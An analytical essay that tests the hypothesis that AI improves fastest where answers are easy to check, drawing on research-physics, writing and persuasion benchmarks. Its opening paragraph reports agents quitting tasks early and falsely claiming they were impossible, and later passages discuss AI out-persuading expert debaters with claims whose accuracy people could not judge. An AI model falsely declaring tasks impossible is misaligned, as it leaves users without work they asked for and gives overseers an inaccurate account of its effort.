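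Some agents gave up long before the time limit. OpenAI's o4-mini typically stopped after 2 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 40, often falsely claiming that a task was impossible or needed too much computation. Taking the best of several attempts at each paper would have raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 22% to 39%. So it sometimes succeeded on tasks that it usually failed, and reinforcement learning can reinforce those successes. The hypothesis therefore predicts that scores will rise quickly once developers train on tasks like these. A slow rise despite such training would be much stronger evidence against the hypothesis than the 2025 scores are.

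### Research-level physics

More than 50 physicists built CritPt, a set of unpublished problems like those a graduate student might meet at the start of a research project. The best model in the first independent evaluation, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 9.1% (The Decoder). Artificial Analysis, which ran that evaluation, now lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 35.7% (*CritPt Benchmark*).

A gain of 1.71 in log-odds in about a year is again too fast to count as an exception, but most of it came early. GPT-5.5 Pro had already scored 30.6%, according to Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, and the gain from there to 35.7% is only 0.23 in log-odds. In October 2026, the comparison site AnotherWrapper ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first, at 32.3%. Scores may be leveling off far below the 97.6% that Astra reached on FrontierMath Tier 4, which tests research mathematics.

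Ease of checking doesn't separate the two tests. The answers in CritPt are numbers, formulas or short Python functions, and an official server grades them, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains. Three other differences could matter:

- CritPt's answer key may contain errors. Its creators have released a revised version, and if some of the original answers were wrong, scores on the original would level off early. Such errors can be common even in simple subjects. Stanford HAI cites a review that found 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be invalid.
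- Models took the original test without tools. On the revised one they can run code. Hugging Face's agent software for physics raised the score of one model, Kimi K2.6, from 8% to 21.4% on the original problems.
- New problems are expensive, and reinforcement learning needs many of them. Grading one more answer costs almost nothing, but it took dozens of physicists to write about 70 problems, whereas developers can collect mathematics problems by the thousand from old contests.

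Results also vary within science when every task has its own automatic tests. On a set of 70 research tasks described by Terminal-Bench, Claude Fable 5 led in the mathematical sciences with 33.3%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 31.4%. In engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol tied for second with 14.8%. The scores are weak evidence of which field is easier for AI, because nobody matched the tasks for difficulty and each field has so few that one or two can change the ranking. But they show that an automatic test doesn't by itself bring a high score.

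### Persuasion

AI now persuades people better than experts do in text conversations, even though no program can read an argument and confirm that it will change a stranger's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

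The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

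Earlier AI systems had been no more persuasive than people on average and had failed to match professional debaters. Persuasion therefore qualifies as an exception, although the older studies used different methods and nobody can calculate a rate of progress to compare with that in mathematics.

The advantage came largely from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had practiced against the AI that had beaten them. But tying with coached elite debaters still takes expert skill, and speed doesn't explain how the AI acquired it.

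Training data fits best among the rival explanations. The internet is full of policy arguments and facts, and a language model can recall them faster than a debater can type. The average number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups in the first two experiments. The setting also removed some human advantages, so AI might do worse in person. Fundraisers could not use their voices or faces, and the two sides were strangers, so nobody could draw on personal knowledge of the other side.

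### Whether a reaction counts as a check

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that persuasion was always verifiable, because people's reactions are easy to collect. This is mostly right by Wei's criteria. People can agree that the more persuasive argument is the one that shifts ratings further. Giving a rating takes seconds once the conversation is over, thousands of people can take part at once, and a scale from 0 to 100 can capture small differences between arguments.

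Immediate ratings are weak on accuracy as a measure of persuasion, because someone's rating can move for many reasons and most of the effect soon disappears. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4. A developer who trained a model on immediate ratings would mostly be rewarding short-lived changes of opinion.

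Ratings also measure only persuasiveness. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a conversation partner was making things up. Wei notes that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and the same is true of a conversation with 37 claims. A conversation's persuasiveness can therefore be easy to check even when its accuracy is not. If verifiability drives progress, a model trained on people's reactions should improve faster in persuasiveness than in accuracy.

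Developers could reward a model for changing minds, but nothing in the experiments shows that they did so with these models. Companies do commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, and people often find the answers they like convincing, so this training may have served as a rough check. Persuasion is therefore good evidence that AI can reach expert level without an answer key, but weaker evidence that it can do so without any feedback.

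Everyday writing raises the same difficulty. On the Arena website, people compare two anonymous answers to their own request and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess, in which a model rated d points above another should win this share of votes:

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best models from four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026. The formula implies that the first would beat the fourth in only about 54% of votes.

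Arena compares models with each other, so its ratings don't measure how close any model is to a skilled human writer. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, compares models' work with that of human professionals. The best model's share of wins and ties rose from just under half at launch in 2025 to 70.9% that December. Its log-odds rose by about 1 within months, more than five times the gain across three generations of Claude on ReplicationBench.

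Here too, easily collected human judgments could have served as a check. Research cited by Stanford HAI suggests that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site instead of general ability, as we would expect if developers were training models toward its voters' tastes. But writing is also what models learn most directly in pretraining, and chat is a major product for these companies. Abundant text, heavy investment and preference training would each lead us to expect fast progress in writing, so this case can't show which explanation is right.

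### When the defences rule out any failure

When AI improves slowly at a checkable task, defenders of the hypothesis usually reply that verifiability is necessary but not sufficient. A model also needs practice, relevant knowledge and, for reading clocks, good enough vision. This is plausible, and the theory of reinforcement learning supports it, since a model that never succeeds learns nothing even from a perfect grader. Persuasion needs a different defence because it casts doubt on whether a check is necessary. Defenders reply that human reactions were the check.

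Each reply is reasonable, but someone who chooses between them after seeing the scores can explain every possible result:

| | AI improves quickly | AI improves slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Obvious check** | The check worked | Something else was missing |
| **No obvious check** | There was a hidden check | There was no check |

A hypothesis that fits all four outcomes can't predict which one will occur. To avoid this, people have to decide which tasks have a way to check answers, and which other conditions those tasks meet, before anyone measures progress.

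Wei's own statement has a similar gap, because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". The clock, astrophysics and CritPt tasks meet that condition, since people have already solved them. But for an open problem in mathematics, nobody may know whether a solution exists, so a defender of the hypothesis can always attribute AI's failure to the problem being impossible. Wei's forecast of success within a few years also has no final date, so no low score can contradict it.

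The law also concerns how easily someone can train AI on a task, which differs from how well a general model performs it. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions to one problem, checks them and improves on the best. It has worked on finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. Wei points out that the system may overfit to that problem and still be useful, because people only want its solution. ClockBench, by contrast, tests general models that may never have been trained to read clocks. The law doesn't cover tasks that nobody trains for, so their failure is compatible with it. The law can explain the uneven abilities of commercial models only with the added assumption that developers choose to train where checking is easy. Records of companies' spending could test that assumption.

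### A version that could fail

A testable version of the hypothesis could cover only tasks that people have solved with the same information the model receives, and on which the model already succeeds occasionally. It would predict that, given equal numbers of training problems and attempts and equal computation, the model will improve more on tasks where the grader is more accurate.

An inexpensive first test would be to train a model to read 100,000 computer-drawn clocks, using the correct times as the answer key, and then test it on face designs it has not seen. The best models already read about half of the clocks in ClockBench correctly, so the training would have correct answers to reinforce. If accuracy on new designs hardly rose, exact checking and plentiful practice would not have been enough, probably because of weak perception. If accuracy rose to the human level, the poor scores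 of 2025 came from a lack of practice.

Researchers could use persuasion to test whether models need a check on their answers to improve at a skill. They could pretrain several models of different sizes on the same kind of text, then teach them all to hold a conversation from the same small set of examples, without any reward based on people's reactions. If the larger models persuaded more people, scale alone would have improved a skill that nobody had graded.

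Neither experiment compares many tasks at once. A study that did could ask raters who have not seen any AI scores to judge each task on Wei's five criteria and on how long an attempt takes. The raters would have to decide beforehand whether human reactions count as a check. A year later, researchers would calculate the correlation between these ratings and the models' gains. With about 30 tasks, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. To have the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, they would need about 85 tasks, five times the 17 fields in Tan and colleagues' comparison of self-improvement loops. If a study of that size found a correlation close to zero, ease of checking would be at most a minor cause of the differences between those tasks.
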